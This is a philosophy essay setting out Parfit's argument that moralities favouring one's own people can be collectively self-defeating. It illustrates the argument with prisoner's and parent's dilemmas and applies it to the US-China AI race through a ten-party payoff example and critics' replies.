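# Partial Morality and the AI Race: Parfit's Argument from Collective Self-Defeat

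## Special duties, prisoner's dilemmas and the AI race

In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a morality of duties to one's own people can fail by its own standard. He claimed that in some cases, if every parent in a town or every government in a group of countries succeeds in putting their own people first, all of those people fare worse than if nobody had done so. The companies and governments developing powerful artificial intelligence (AI) may be in such a case. They are competing to stay ahead, and the American government, for one, says openly that it competes for the sake of its own citizens. If each government and firm does right by its own people, can all those people end up worse off? If so, does that show that we have misdescribed the duty to one's own people?

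Even if the race leaves everybody worse off, that doesn't settle the second question. Parfit took this kind of result as evidence of a moral mistake, but someone could hold that every party did its duty and that the result is only a misfortune. Parfit's reasons depend on a few definitions.

### Duties to one's own

A special obligation is a duty that a person owes to particular people because of some relation to them. For example, a mother must make sure her own son has dinner before she worries about feeding children across town. Parfit lists many people to whom we owe such duties, including our children, parents, friends, pupils, patients, clients, those we represent and our fellow citizens. He thought that ordinary morality consists largely of these duties, and he called it common-sense morality, or M.

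Under M, the priority owed to one's own people has limits. A parent shouldn't spare her child a bruise when she could save a stranger's life. But she should save her child from a harm even if she could have saved a stranger from a somewhat greater one. Parfit's problem arises only in cases like the second, where a duty to one's own people outweighs a somewhat larger benefit to someone else.

A moral aim is what a person should try to achieve according to a moral theory, apart from the aim of not acting wrongly. When a girl falls into a river, her father's moral aim is that she gets out safely, whoever rescues her. If a stranger on the bank swims better, the father would be wrong to insist on going in himself. Parfit excludes the aim of not acting wrongly because people who follow a theory perfectly always achieve it, however badly things go for the girl. Counting it would hide the kind of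 failure he was looking for.

An agent-relative moral theory gives different people different aims. Two fathers at a swimming pool who each have the aim "that my child is safe" have different aims, because they have different children. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aim, so both fathers would have the aim "that children are safe", and each would watch the whole pool. M is mostly agent-relative. So is the outlook of most governments, which, as Parfit observed, believe they ought to give priority to the interests of their own citizens.

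### The prisoner's dilemma

Parfit's cases are modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory that doesn't involve morality. The police question two prisoners, A and B, separately about a crime they committed together. Each must choose whether to confess without knowing what the other has chosen, and their sentences depend on both choices.

| | B confesses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
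| **A confesses** | 10 years each | A goes free, B gets 12 years |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 12 years, B goes free | 2 years each |

If B confesses, A gets 10 years by confessing and 12 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A goes free by confessing and gets 2 years by staying silent. Confessing saves A two years either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B can reason the same way, so both confess and serve 10 years each, when they would have served only 2 each if both had stayed silent.

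The arithmetic behind the table is simple. Write *a* = 1 if A confesses and *a* = 0 if not, and the same for B with *b*. Then A's sentence in years is

2 − 2*a* + 10*b*

and B's is 2 − 2*b* + 10*a*. Each confession takes two years off the confessor's sentence and puts ten on the other prisoner's. When both confess, each gains two and loses ten, which is how they get from 2 years to 10. Neither has reasoned badly. Each controls only the small term in his own sentence, and the other prisoner controls the large one.

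A prisoner's dilemma is a case in which one choice is better for each party whatever the others do, yet each is worse off if all make that choice than if none do. It can involve any number of people. In one of Parfit's examples, each commuter gets to work faster by car, but if they all drive, the traffic makes each of them slower than if they had all taken the bus.

The dilemma depends on the condition "whatever the others do". If A's silence would lead B to stay silent too, A would in effect be choosing between 2 years in prison and 10, and the dilemma would vanish. Parfit thought true two-party cases are rare outside prisons and game theory, since people who deal with each other repeatedly can reward or punish one another later. So although the AI race is often called a prisoner's dilemma, whether it is one remains an open question.

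### When a theory defeats itself

Parfit used the dilemma to define a fault in theories. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating when everyone's successfully following it will certainly cause the aims it gives each person to be achieved less well than if no one had followed it.

The theory that everyone should do whatever is best for himself gives prisoner A the aim of a short sentence for A, and prisoner B the aim of a short sentence for B. Both follow the theory successfully when they confess, since each then does the best he can for himself. But each serves 10 years, when each would have served only 2 if both had ignored the theory. So in this case the theory is directly collectively self-defeating.

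Three words in the definition matter when the parties are countries. "Successfully" excludes failed attempts to follow the theory, so a government that races badly provides no evidence about the theory it was following. "All" means all the members of some group, not everyone alive, so anyone who applies the definition to AI has to name the group, which might be two governments or half a dozen firms. "Each" means that every party's aims must be worse achieved. If a race left Americans somewhat better off and Chinese citizens very much worse off, the definition would not fit, even if the world had lost enormously, because one party's aims would have been better achieved.

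In indirect self-defeat, by contrast, the harm comes from trying to follow a theory, or from being disposed always to follow it. For example, someone who cares only about his own happiness may end up less happy than if he had cared about other things too, even if he never picks the option that is worse for him.

Only agent-relative theories can be directly collectively self-defeating. Suppose prisoners A and B both wanted to minimize the total years they serve. Confessing shortens the confessor's sentence by two years but lengthens the other's by ten, raising the total by eight, so each would stay silent. More generally, when everyone shares one aim and their acts together achieve it as well as possible, nobody could have served it better by acting differently, so everyone was following the theory. People with a shared aim can still fail to coordinate, as when two of them each prepare for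 a plan that the other has dropped, but they never have to disobey their theory to get the best result.

M has no such protection. If the prisoners are replaced by two parents, each with a child to protect, the payoffs can be the same even though neither parent is selfish. Parfit thinks the problem comes from giving priority, whether to oneself or to others. A government that puts its citizens first is in this respect in the same position as a prisoner who puts himself first, though most of us think much better of the government.

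### Who is racing, and for whom

Here, racing means developing AI faster or less safely to stay ahead. Restraint means accepting delay or other disadvantages to lower a risk that the parties share, such as people losing control of a very capable system.

As of late 2026, the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, *New York Times*, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead. The United States also has a clear advantage in access to advanced chips. The six-month estimate covers only one kind of progress, however, and according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other kinds as well.

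The AI race involves two contests, one between firms and one between states, and "one's own people" means something different in each. A firm has special obligations to its shareholders, staff and customers, while a government has them to its citizens. In the United States the two contests are hard to separate, because the government expects private companies to provide the country's lead in AI. On 29 September 2026 it announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

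*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, states a special obligation to Americans about as directly as a government document is likely to. In it, three officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, describe the country as being in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They write that winning it would bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". They promise higher living standards for all Americans and say that workers and their families will share in the gains.

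The language has barely changed since. President Trump's order of November 2025, which Ballotpedia reproduces in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a "race for global technology dominance". In June 2026 the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeated the aim that the country "continues to dominate globally". Members of both parties supported keeping the American lead at a congressional hearing that month, according to Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026). In September Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The government's page *America's Super Intelligence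 Initiatives* therefore uses that term: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." There too, the promised golden age is "for the American people".

These statements conflate two aims that Parfit's argument requires us to separate. Dominance is a matter of rank, and only one country can have it. If each country's final aim were simply to come first, racing could not defeat the aims of both, because one can fall behind only if the other moves ahead. But both countries' populations can lose health, prosperity and safety at the same time. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio mostly present dominance as the route to such benefits, and on that reading a race could in principle be self-defeating. The foreword to the same plan is harder to read this way, because Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. If a nation is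 secure only when it is stronger than its rival, then part of its aim is rank.

American officials acknowledge that the technology has risks, which they also describe in national terms. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House executive order behind the June fact sheet, Trump stated that advanced AI capabilities "make our Nation stronger" but also raise new national security concerns. Risks to a country's own people are the relevant ones for Parfit's argument, which depends on whether those people would do better if both sides held back and doesn't require their government to care about foreigners.

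China's official texts are very different. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released in the same month as the American plan, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Its aims are agent-neutral: a safe and fair digital future for all, help for developing countries, shared standards, and a widely recognised framework for AI safety. It does not state that China must lead. A year later, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a similar plan, with measures to promote open-source development and narrow the global "intelligence divide", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

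The plans' agent-neutral language may be weak evidence of China's priorities. Both plans came out at an international conference in Shanghai, and governments tend to speak of humanity on such occasions. Some of the language would also serve China's own interests. The 2025 plan calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and it appeared in the same month that Washington announced tighter enforcement of its controls on chip exports. Volz and Metz wrote that both countries regard the race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage, and that they deeply distrust each other. Nearly all governments give their own citizens some priority, and China's probably does too.

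Still, the evidence is stronger for the United States than for China. The US government has written many times that it is racing for its own people, while the claim that China's government does the same is a fairly safe inference from outside reporting and from how states usually behave. This difference matters because Parfit's argument is about parties who all hold agent-relative aims. If China's leaders meant every word of the 2025 plan, they would be pursuing a different kind of aim from the Americans, and only the Americans would be following the sort of morality that Parfit thought could be self-defeating.

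## How favouring one's own can be worse for everyone's own

Agent-relative aims don't cause trouble by themselves. Two parents in different cities can each put their own child first for twenty years without making either child worse off. Parfit named three conditions under which people who follow the same theory may defeat one another's aims:

1. The theory gives different people different aims.
2. How well each person achieves those aims depends partly on what others do.
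3. No one's choice affects what the others choose.

The parents in different cities have different aims, but neither needs anything from the other, so they never get in each other's way.

Even when all three conditions hold, the result depends on how much each choice is worth. Suppose two people follow the same agent-relative theory, and each must choose between advancing her own aim by some amount *x* and advancing the other's by a larger amount *y*. Looking after her own aim adds *x* to it whatever the other person does, while helping the other adds nothing to it. So each follows the theory by looking after her own aim, and if both do so, each aim advances by *x*. If both had helped instead, each aim would have advanced by the larger amount *y*. Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics* that either person would do best by tricking the other into helping without helping in return.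 Her own aim would then advance by *x* + *y*, and the other's would not advance at all.

Two people who shared an aim would not have this problem, because *x* and *y* would count towards the same total and both would choose *y*. There might also be no problem if each person's choice influenced the other's, since someone who gave up *x* might then get *y* back. Such influence is easier to rule out among ten thousand parents in a town than among a handful of governments.

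### What a shared aim prevents

People who share an aim can still do badly together, and Parfit had to word his definition carefully to allow for this. Suppose two doctors both want only to save as many patients as they can, and each must pick plan 1, 2 or 3 without consulting the other. They save the most patients if one picks plan 2 and the other plan 3. Both picking plan 2 is second-best, both picking plan 1 is third-best, and every other combination is bad.

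If both doctors pick plan 1, each has followed the theory, because switching alone would have made things worse. If both pick plan 2, neither has followed it, because either could have done better by switching to plan 3. Yet more patients survive when both pick plan 2. So two people who follow their theory can do worse than two people who don't, even though they want the same thing.

Parfit didn't count this as self-defeat, because the doctors would also have been following the theory if one had picked plan 2 and the other plan 3, which would have given the best result. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two people who follow an agent-relative theory are certain to miss the outcome that would have been better for both. So a theory counts as directly collectively self-defeating only if following it will *certainly* make things worse.

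This gives agent-neutral theories fairly little protection. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, describes two people who care only about everyone's welfare. They produce 20 units of welfare if both choose option 1, 10 if both choose option 2, and none if their choices differ. If both choose option 2, neither could have done more good by acting differently, so each has done the best act available. They might avoid this outcome by treating each other's choice as a coin toss, since option 1 would then be worth 10 units on average and option 2 only 5. But many game theorists reject that reasoning, and it gives the wrong answer when success requires many people to take part.

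To show this, Hayward imagines a group of idealistic graduates who can either press for political reform or earn money and give it to charity. Reform would do more good, but only if a great many of them join in. If each graduate treats each of the others' choices as a coin toss, each expects too few to choose reform, so they all give to charity. None of them has been selfish or favoured their own family or country.

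This example doesn't refute Parfit's claim, because graduates who all chose reform would be doing the most good they could, and so would graduates who all gave to charity. But it does suggest that impartial governments could get stuck in a race. To get out, they would need only enough confidence in one another. Governments that put their own citizens first might still have a reason to race even if they were quite sure that the others would hold back.

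### Parents who cannot talk to each other

Parfit used three cases, called Parent's Dilemmas, to show how common-sense morality, or M, can be self-defeating. In Case One, two parents can't communicate. Each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm.

Parfit left the details open, so suppose Ruth has a daughter and Omar has a son, and each child has two illnesses. A clinic lets each parent assign one dose of medicine and asks them separately which child should get it. Ruth's dose would spare her daughter three days of pain or Omar's son five days. Omar's dose would spare his son three days or Ruth's daughter five. Without medicine, each child will be in pain for eight days.

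| | Omar treats his son | Omar treats Ruth's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth treats her daughter** | 5 days of pain for each child | None for the daughter, 8 days for the son |
| **Ruth treats Omar's son** | 8 days for the daughter, none for the son | 3 days of pain for each child |

If Omar treats his son, Ruth's daughter is in pain for five days if Ruth treats her and eight if Ruth doesn't. If Omar treats the daughter, she has no pain if Ruth treats her too and three days of pain if Ruth doesn't. Either way, Ruth spares her daughter three days of pain by treating her, and Omar can reason in the same way about his son. So both parents treat their own child, and both children are in pain for five days instead of the three they would have had if each parent had treated the other's child.

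The case depends on the size of the two harms, because M gives only limited priority to one's own child. If Ruth's dose would have saved the boy's life, M would require her to send it to him, and she would face no dilemma. If it would have spared him only two days of pain, both children would do best when both parents looked after their own. The problem arises when the dose would help the other child more, but not by enough to override the parent's duty to their own.

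Case Two has the same structure as Case One, with benefits in place of harms. Each parent can either benefit their own child or give the other's child a somewhat greater benefit. Each parent again wants things to go well for their own child, whoever brings this about.

A parent might object to that description of her aim. Ruth may think that some things ought to come from her, and that if a neighbour taught her daughter to swim, something would be missing even if the girl swam just as well. Parfit thought this objection may be right about some benefits, since parental care may be more than a means. It wouldn't be right about rescue from harm, as in the case of the father whose daughter fell into the river.

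This objection seems to let M avoid the charge of collective self-defeat. If Ruth's aim is that she herself benefit her daughter, nothing Omar does for the girl can achieve it for her, so her success may seem no longer to depend on him.

Parfit's Case Three shows that favouring one's own can still be worse for everyone's own. Each parent can either enable themselves to give their own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give theirs a somewhat greater one. Suppose Ruth and Omar work at the same hospital and each wants to teach their own child to swim. Without conferring, each fills in a form that will either keep two evenings a week free for themselves or give the other three. Each will have two evenings for lessons if both keep their own, but three if both give them away. Ruth wants to teach her daughter herself, but to do that she needs free evenings, which Omar can give her.

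The change of aim affects how one parent can help the other, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. In Case Two Omar can achieve Ruth's aim directly by benefiting her daughter, while in Case Three he can only put Ruth in a position to achieve it. In both cases, each parent achieves their own aim better by putting it first, whatever the other does, but if both do this, both achieve their aims less well than if neither did.

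A government could redescribe its aim in the same way, saying that its duty is to protect its citizens itself, not merely to see that they are safe. Foreign governments can't carry out that duty for it, but they could make it easier, for instance by slowing down enough to give the government time to test new AI systems before its citizens come to depend on them.

The problem can affect even people who aren't favouring anybody. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, discusses a case that the philosophers Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau devised. Charlie and Debbie each have a powerful desire to kill, and each will kill three children unless somebody intervenes. Each has a drug and can either take it, which would reduce their own killings by one, or give it to the other, which would reduce the other's killings by two.

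If Charlie and Debbie each have the moral aim of not killing, each should take their own drug, since they will then kill one fewer child whatever the other does. But each then kills two children, when each would have killed only one if they had treated each other. Neither has a special tie to any of the children, but their aims are still agent-relative, because Charlie's is that Charlie not kill and Debbie's is that Debbie not kill.

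Parfit made the general point in terms of duties. Whenever people can either carry out some of their own duties or enable others to carry out more of theirs, they may all carry out fewer if each puts their own first. The argument could therefore apply to a wider range of motives in AI. A company that cared only about never releasing an unsafe system itself, for example, might have to choose between making its own systems a little safer and helping its rivals make theirs safer by a larger amount.

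### Fishermen, lawyers and governments

Dilemmas between two parents are as rare as other two-party dilemmas, but larger groups get into them easily. Among thousands of parents, one parent's choice is very unlikely to change what most of the others do, even if they can all talk freely.

Many of these larger dilemmas involve public goods, such as clean air, which benefit people whether or not they helped to produce them. A parent who spends nothing on reducing pollution can spend the money on her own child, who breathes the same air as the other children. This makes her child better off whatever the other parents do. But if no parent contributes, all the children may be worse off than if every parent had. Chappell gives the example of climate change, where people may put their own family's material wellbeing first and leave everyone worse off.

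In the Fisherman's Dilemma, each fisherman contributes by limiting his catch. Poor fishermen are trying to catch enough to feed their children, and there are fewer fish every year. A man who limits his catch leaves more for the others, but his own children eat slightly less than they would have, however many others limit theirs. If nobody limits his catch, all the children eat much less than if everybody did. Fishermen devoted to their children would empty the sea in the same way as fishermen who cared only about their own dinners. The outcome is still worse if each father's aim is to provide for his children himself, because all the fathers will have less to provide.

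Parfit also described the Prisoner's Lawyer's Dilemma, in which the two prisoners' lawyers must choose for them. Each lawyer has a duty to her own client, and whatever the other lawyer does, she can save her client two years by having him confess. But if both lawyers do their duty, both clients serve 10 years when they could have served 2. Any dilemma between self-interested parties may become a moral dilemma if other people have a duty to act on those parties' behalf.

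In one respect the lawyers are in a harder position than the prisoners. A prisoner who stays silent for the other's sake gives up two years of his own life, which we might admire, but a lawyer who did the same would be giving up two years of her client's life, and he could fairly complain of betrayal. We can urge selfish people to be more moral, but the lawyers' problem arises because each is already doing what we expect of a conscientious lawyer.

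Governments are in a similar position to the lawyers. Parfit thought that the citizens of every country can end up worse off if all governments put their own citizens first than if none does, and that this can happen in several ways. Fishing in a shared ocean is an obvious candidate. When ministers win larger quotas for their own crews, every country's crews can end up with less to catch. But putting citizens first isn't generally harmful. A government that spends its taxes on its own schools usually takes little from foreigners, and foreign children would seldom gain more if every government sent that money abroad. Parfit's remark applies where one country's policy has large effects on people in other countries, as AI policy would if a single careless developer could cause a disaster that crossed borders.

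### An example with ten parties

Suppose that ten parties, which could be governments or firms, are developing powerful AI, and each must choose between racing and restraint. If a party chooses restraint, its own people lose 3.5 units of benefit. But every party's people, including its own, also gain 1 unit, because its restraint lowers a risk that they all share. No party's choice affects what another party chooses.

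Write *m* for the number of other parties that choose restraint. A party that races gets *m* for its own people, since they gain 1 unit from each of the others that holds back. A party that chooses restraint gets

*m* + 1 − 3.5 = *m* − 2.5

for its own people. So racing is always better for a party's own people by 2.5 units.

| Other parties that choose restraint | Result for a party's own people if it races | Result if it chooses restraint |
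|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.5 |

Each party's people get 0 units if all ten parties race and 6.5 if all ten choose restraint. Every party that follows M races, because racing is better for its own people whatever the others do. If all ten follow M, each party's people therefore miss out on 6.5 units.

As with the prisoners, each party controls only a small part of its own people's result. A party that chooses restraint takes 2.5 units from its own people and gives the other parties' people 9 in total. When all ten choose restraint, each party's people lose 2.5 through its choice and gain 9 through the others' choices. An impartial party would choose restraint whatever the others did, since its restraint would always add 6.5 to the total.

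Universal restraint isn't stable among parties that follow M. If nine hold back and one races, the racer's people get 9 instead of 6.5, while the other nine peoples each drop from 6.5 to 5.5. If fewer hold back, they may or may not end up better off than if everyone had raced. Parfit's proposed revision of M depends on how many must hold back for them to be better off.

One unit could stand for a day of healthy life for the average citizen. If a country showed restraint, its own citizens would then lose 3.5 days each, perhaps because new medical treatments reached them later or their economy grew more slowly. Its restraint would also give one day to the average citizen of each of the ten countries, by making a worldwide accident less likely. For firms, the units could be money for shareholders, staff and customers. Zero is the level people reach when everyone races, which might be well above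 how they live today, so a negative figure means only that they fall below that level. All the figures are illustrative, not estimates of what AI will do.

The example has the same structure as the public goods game, a standard case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player can put a fixed sum into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the total by a factor greater than one and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. In the example, the sum is 3.5 and the factor is about 2.9, since each contribution of 3.5 produces 10 units in all.

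The dilemma would still arise if the figures were quite different. Suppose restraint still involves a loss of 3.5 to a party's own people, and let *b* be the benefit that one party's restraint gives to each people. Racing is better for a party's own people if *b* is less than 3.5. Universal restraint is better than universal racing if 10*b* is more than 3.5, that is, if *b* is more than 0.35. So the dilemma holds for any benefit between 0.35 and 3.5.

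Outside that range, the parties can follow M without defeating their own aims. Someone who thinks a country greatly endangers its own citizens by racing may put *b* above 3.5, in which case each government should hold back for its own citizens' sake and only has to recognise this. Someone who thinks the shared risk is tiny may put *b* below 0.35, in which case racing is better for everybody. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma have to reject both views.

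They also depend on a fairly strong duty to one's own people. In the example, a party that races gains 2.5 units for its own people and withholds 9 from the other populations combined. If M required a government to accept a loss of 2.5 for its own citizens whenever foreigners would gain more than three times as much, all ten parties would already be required to hold back. The example assumes that M doesn't require this, at least when the 9 units are spread over nine other populations.

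Two further simplifications could matter more than the exact figures. One is that a party gives up the same amount by holding back, however many others do so too. In practice, a country that slows down while nine rivals race ahead presumably gives up more than one that slows down along with everyone else. If the amount fell below 1 unit once all the others were holding back, restraint would be better for the last party's own people, and the ten parties would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

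The other simplification is that every act of restraint does the same amount of good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes games in which cooperation achieves nothing until enough people take part. Suppose restraint gave nobody anything until seven parties joined in, and then gave each party's people 7 units. A party that knew six others were holding back could bring its own people 7 units by giving up 3.5, so it should hold back too. A voter in a large electorate can almost never know that her vote will decide the result, but one of ten governments might well know that it was the seventh to hold back.

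## Whether collective self-defeat shows a morality to be mistaken

In the example with ten parties, every party that follows common-sense morality races, and each party's people miss out on 6.5 units. Someone who believes in M could accept all of this without changing her mind. Each government did its duty, she might say, and doing one's duty sometimes turns out badly. Parfit thought that the bad result revealed a fault in M itself. He gave his fullest argument for this in 1984, and it runs roughly as follows:

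1. In some cases, if everyone successfully follows M, everyone achieves the aims M gives them less well than if no one had followed it.
2. It matters whether people achieve those aims, and it matters by each person's own standard, whatever an impartial observer would say.
3. A morality answers the question "How should we all act?", so it has to succeed when everyone follows it.
4. M fails to do so in these cases, so it is mistaken about them and we should revise it.

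Parfit had another argument for people who deny that a morality has to succeed when everyone follows it. He thought M is mistaken even if they are right, because it leaves out the effects of what people do together.

### How often M defeats itself

Parfit claimed that in countless cases, when everyone favours their own people, everyone's people do worse. Adams doubted this in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989). The fishermen seem to be such a case, but Adams thought that when people have good moral grounds for favouring their own, some families usually gain while others lose. Suppose the parents in a city hire private tutors before a school entrance exam. Children with the best tutors do better than they would have if nobody had hired one, and other children do worse. M isn't collectively self-defeating here, because some parents achieve their aims better.

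According to Adams, loyalty and impartiality conflict deeply in cases of that kind, but only shallowly where everyone gains from cooperating, since "none can reasonably feel betrayed by their special protectors".

This limits Parfit's argument but doesn't refute it, because even one clear case would show that M needs revising somewhere. But if an AI race left the winner's citizens better off, a complaint on the losers' behalf would have to rest on fairness or on the total harm.

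### By whose standard M fails

A believer in M might say that the children's hunger in the fishing village is a misfortune, but that their fathers could have prevented it only by acting wrongly. Parfit replied that this assumes what is in dispute. If M is mistaken about such cases, a father who limits his catch does nothing wrong. Even if we think avoiding wrongdoing matters more than anything else, that doesn't help us decide which acts are wrong.

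She could go further and say that once everyone has done their duty, it doesn't matter how things turn out. Parfit thought this might be true of trivial promises. If I promise to post a friend's letter and a flood closes the post office, perhaps nothing important has gone wrong. But nobody thinks the outcome doesn't matter when a child is in pain. If it didn't matter whether children were hungry, M would be a set of pointless rules, "intended merely to test our obedience".

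Parfit expected critics to accuse him of relying on consequentialism, the view that what matters morally is how good outcomes are, judged impartially. Using that view against M would be unfair, because M is not consequentialist. His answer can be illustrated with Ruth, who can spare her daughter three days of pain or Omar's son five. If Omar has no medicine to give, then under M Ruth should treat her daughter, and the children suffer more in total than they had to. An impartial observer might object, but M isn't self-defeating here, because Ruth has achieved her own aim as well as she could. If Omar has a dose too and both parents treat their own child, each child suffers more than if the parents had treated each other's. Ruth can regret this purely for her daughter's sake, just as a selfish prisoner can regret a ten-year sentence without caring how long the other man serves.

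Parfit also allowed for aims that concern what we do, as in Case Three, where each parent wants to be the one who benefits their child. Adams thought that even this description favours consequentialism, because "that I benefit my child" is still a state of affairs, which other people could help to bring about. Many people who reject consequentialism think instead in terms of an action, "to benefit my child", which nobody else can do for me.

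Adams illustrates the difference with a doctor. If her aim is that she do the best for her patients over her whole career, she might give today's patient slightly worse treatment to earn money for equipment that would help many more patients later. If her aim is to do the best for her patients, she treats the one in front of her as well as she can, even if she foresees that she will do less for the others. A doctor with the second aim already knows that acting on her principle can make her overall record worse, so a worse record gives her no reason to think the principle has failed.

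That is a good defence of some duties. A government that refuses to torture prisoners isn't trying to minimise the torture it commits over the next fifty years, and it shouldn't torture one prisoner now to avoid torturing two later. But the defence works less well for duties to protect and provide. A fisherman feeds his children so that they won't go hungry. If he said his duty was only to feed them today, and that it didn't matter to him whether he could feed them next year, we would think he had misunderstood his duty. A government's duty to keep its citizens safe seems much more like the fisherman's duty than the duty not to torture.

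### Whether a morality has to work when everyone follows it

The theory that everyone should do what is best for himself is also collectively self-defeating in prisoner's dilemmas, but this is not a problem for its supporters, because the theory is only about what it is rational for each individual to do. Adams compares it to an investment adviser or a sports coach, who never promises that her advice will work as well if everybody else takes it. If the prisoners were choosing a code for everyone to live by, the theory implies that they should choose some version of morality instead of the theory itself.

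Parfit thought that M couldn't make the same excuse, because on most views a morality is a code for all of us. An example in Fullhart's *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (2023) helps to show why. As the founders of a utopian community discuss how to live together, one member proposes a plan. Another shows that, by the first member's own values, everyone would do much better if they all followed a different plan. The first member readily agrees, but says she never claimed that they should *all* follow her plan, only that *each* of them should. The others are unimpressed by this reply, as most of us would be.

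Two well-known accounts of morality support Parfit. Immanuel Kant held that people should do only what they could rationally will everyone to do. A parent can't rationally will that all parents put their own children first when this would be worse for everyone's children, including hers. Constructivists hold that a morality is something a society makes, or something its members would rationally agree to. Its members would hardly agree to a rule that left all their own children worse off. So people who accept either account have to revise M. Parfit added that, under M itself, parents who could talk to one another ought to promise not to follow M.

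Parfit restated the argument in *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote that moral theories "condemn themselves" when they are directly self-defeating at the collective level. By then he was arguing that the best versions of Kant's ethics, consequentialism and contractualism (which bases morality on principles that everyone could accept) lead to the same theory. He believed that none of these versions could defeat itself in this way.

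Adams called the demand for universal success "implausibly romantic". Nobody has ever followed a morality perfectly, and a whole population certainly never will, so it is hard to see why it should count against M that another code would do better in a world that can't exist. Adams proposed asking what would happen if a society publicly encouraged a code and taught it to its children, and people followed it as imperfectly as they follow any code. M might do badly on that test, but Parfit's cases don't show that it would. Adams thought consequentialism might do worse. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had suspected that it would be better not to teach his own theory to the public, and Adams considered this a more serious flaw in a moral theory than any Parfit had found in M.

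Parfit assumed perfect success to exclude results caused by people's failures, but his conclusion doesn't always depend on that assumption. Suppose eight of the ten parties obey whatever code they have learned, and the other two do the opposite. If the code is M, eight parties race, and their people get 2 units each, while the people of the two that hold back get −1.5. If the code requires restraint, eight parties hold back, and their people get 4.5 units each, while the racers' people get 8. Everybody in the second case is better off than anybody in the first.

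However, fewer parties might obey a code that requires restraint, because obeying it means giving something up. If only five of the ten parties obeyed it, their people would get 1.5 units each, less than most people get in the world where eight parties follow M. So Adams is right that the test should take account of how people actually behave, but a morality that fails when everyone follows it can also fail when most people do.

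Chappell questions whether the purpose of morality is collective, using a case from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A human must decide whether to cooperate with an alien that cares only about how many paperclips exist. If both cooperate, they save 2 billion lives and two paperclips. If neither does, they save 1 billion lives and one paperclip. But whatever the alien does, the human saves a billion more lives by not cooperating, and loses only two paperclips. Chappell suggests that cooperation may be valuable only as a means to worthwhile goals. If so, morality might be about each person pursuing such goals rather than about how well we all do together.

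The human should surely save the extra billion lives. But Parfit's argument is about people who follow the same morality, and the human and the alien don't, because M doesn't tell anyone to care about paperclips. The case does suggest that we owe the other side cooperation only if its aims have some value. Two governments that both want their citizens to be safe easily meet that condition.

### What each should do and what all should do

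Parfit's separate argument comes from his list of five mistakes he thought people make in "moral mathematics". The second is to ignore the effects of sets of acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so neither has made things worse, even though together they have killed him. Parfit thought that in such cases each person acts wrongly if they belong to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

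As Chappell explains, what each person would have done otherwise therefore matters. Suppose Sam is about to kill a man, and Jane can save someone else's life only by killing the man first. If Jane would have killed him even without Sam, both act wrongly. If she kills him only because he is about to die anyway, Sam alone acts wrongly.

Parfit believed that M involves the second mistake whenever it is self-defeating, because people who follow M consider only what their own acts will achieve. But in the shooters' case we must consider both shots together to see any harm, whereas in the parents' case we can see the effects of Ruth's choice by considering it alone. She knows that her dose would spare Omar's son five days of pain, and she decides that her daughter's three days count for more. If she has made a mistake, it seems to lie in how much extra weight she gives her daughter, not in how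 she assesses the effects of her choice.

The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1987 that a group can act wrongly even though each of its members acts rightly. In his example, everyone on a busy road is driving at 80 kilometres an hour, and it would be safer if they all drove at 60. But a single driver who slowed to 60 would cause a lot of dangerous overtaking. So each driver should stay at 80, although together they should all be driving at 60. If Jackson is right, a group's acting wrongly doesn't show that any member has made a mistake. Parfit accepted this distinction between what a group should do and what each member should do in an unpublished manuscript of 1988, from which Fullhart quotes. On this view, one person deciding how to act should treat other people's choices as fixed, but a group deciding together shouldn't treat its members' choices that way.

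Mark Budolfson, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that the road is a good example. A driver who can't safely drop to 60 at once can still slow down slightly. If everyone keeps doing that, they will all reach 60 without causing any accidents.

Fullhart develops the distinction into a general defence of self-defeating theories. The "Act Perspective" compares the options open to one person, given what she knows about how others will choose. The "Pattern Perspective" compares whole combinations of choices. A theory can imply that each prisoner should confess and also that both staying silent is better than both confessing. These judgments are consistent because the first compares one prisoner's two options and the second compares two pairs of choices.

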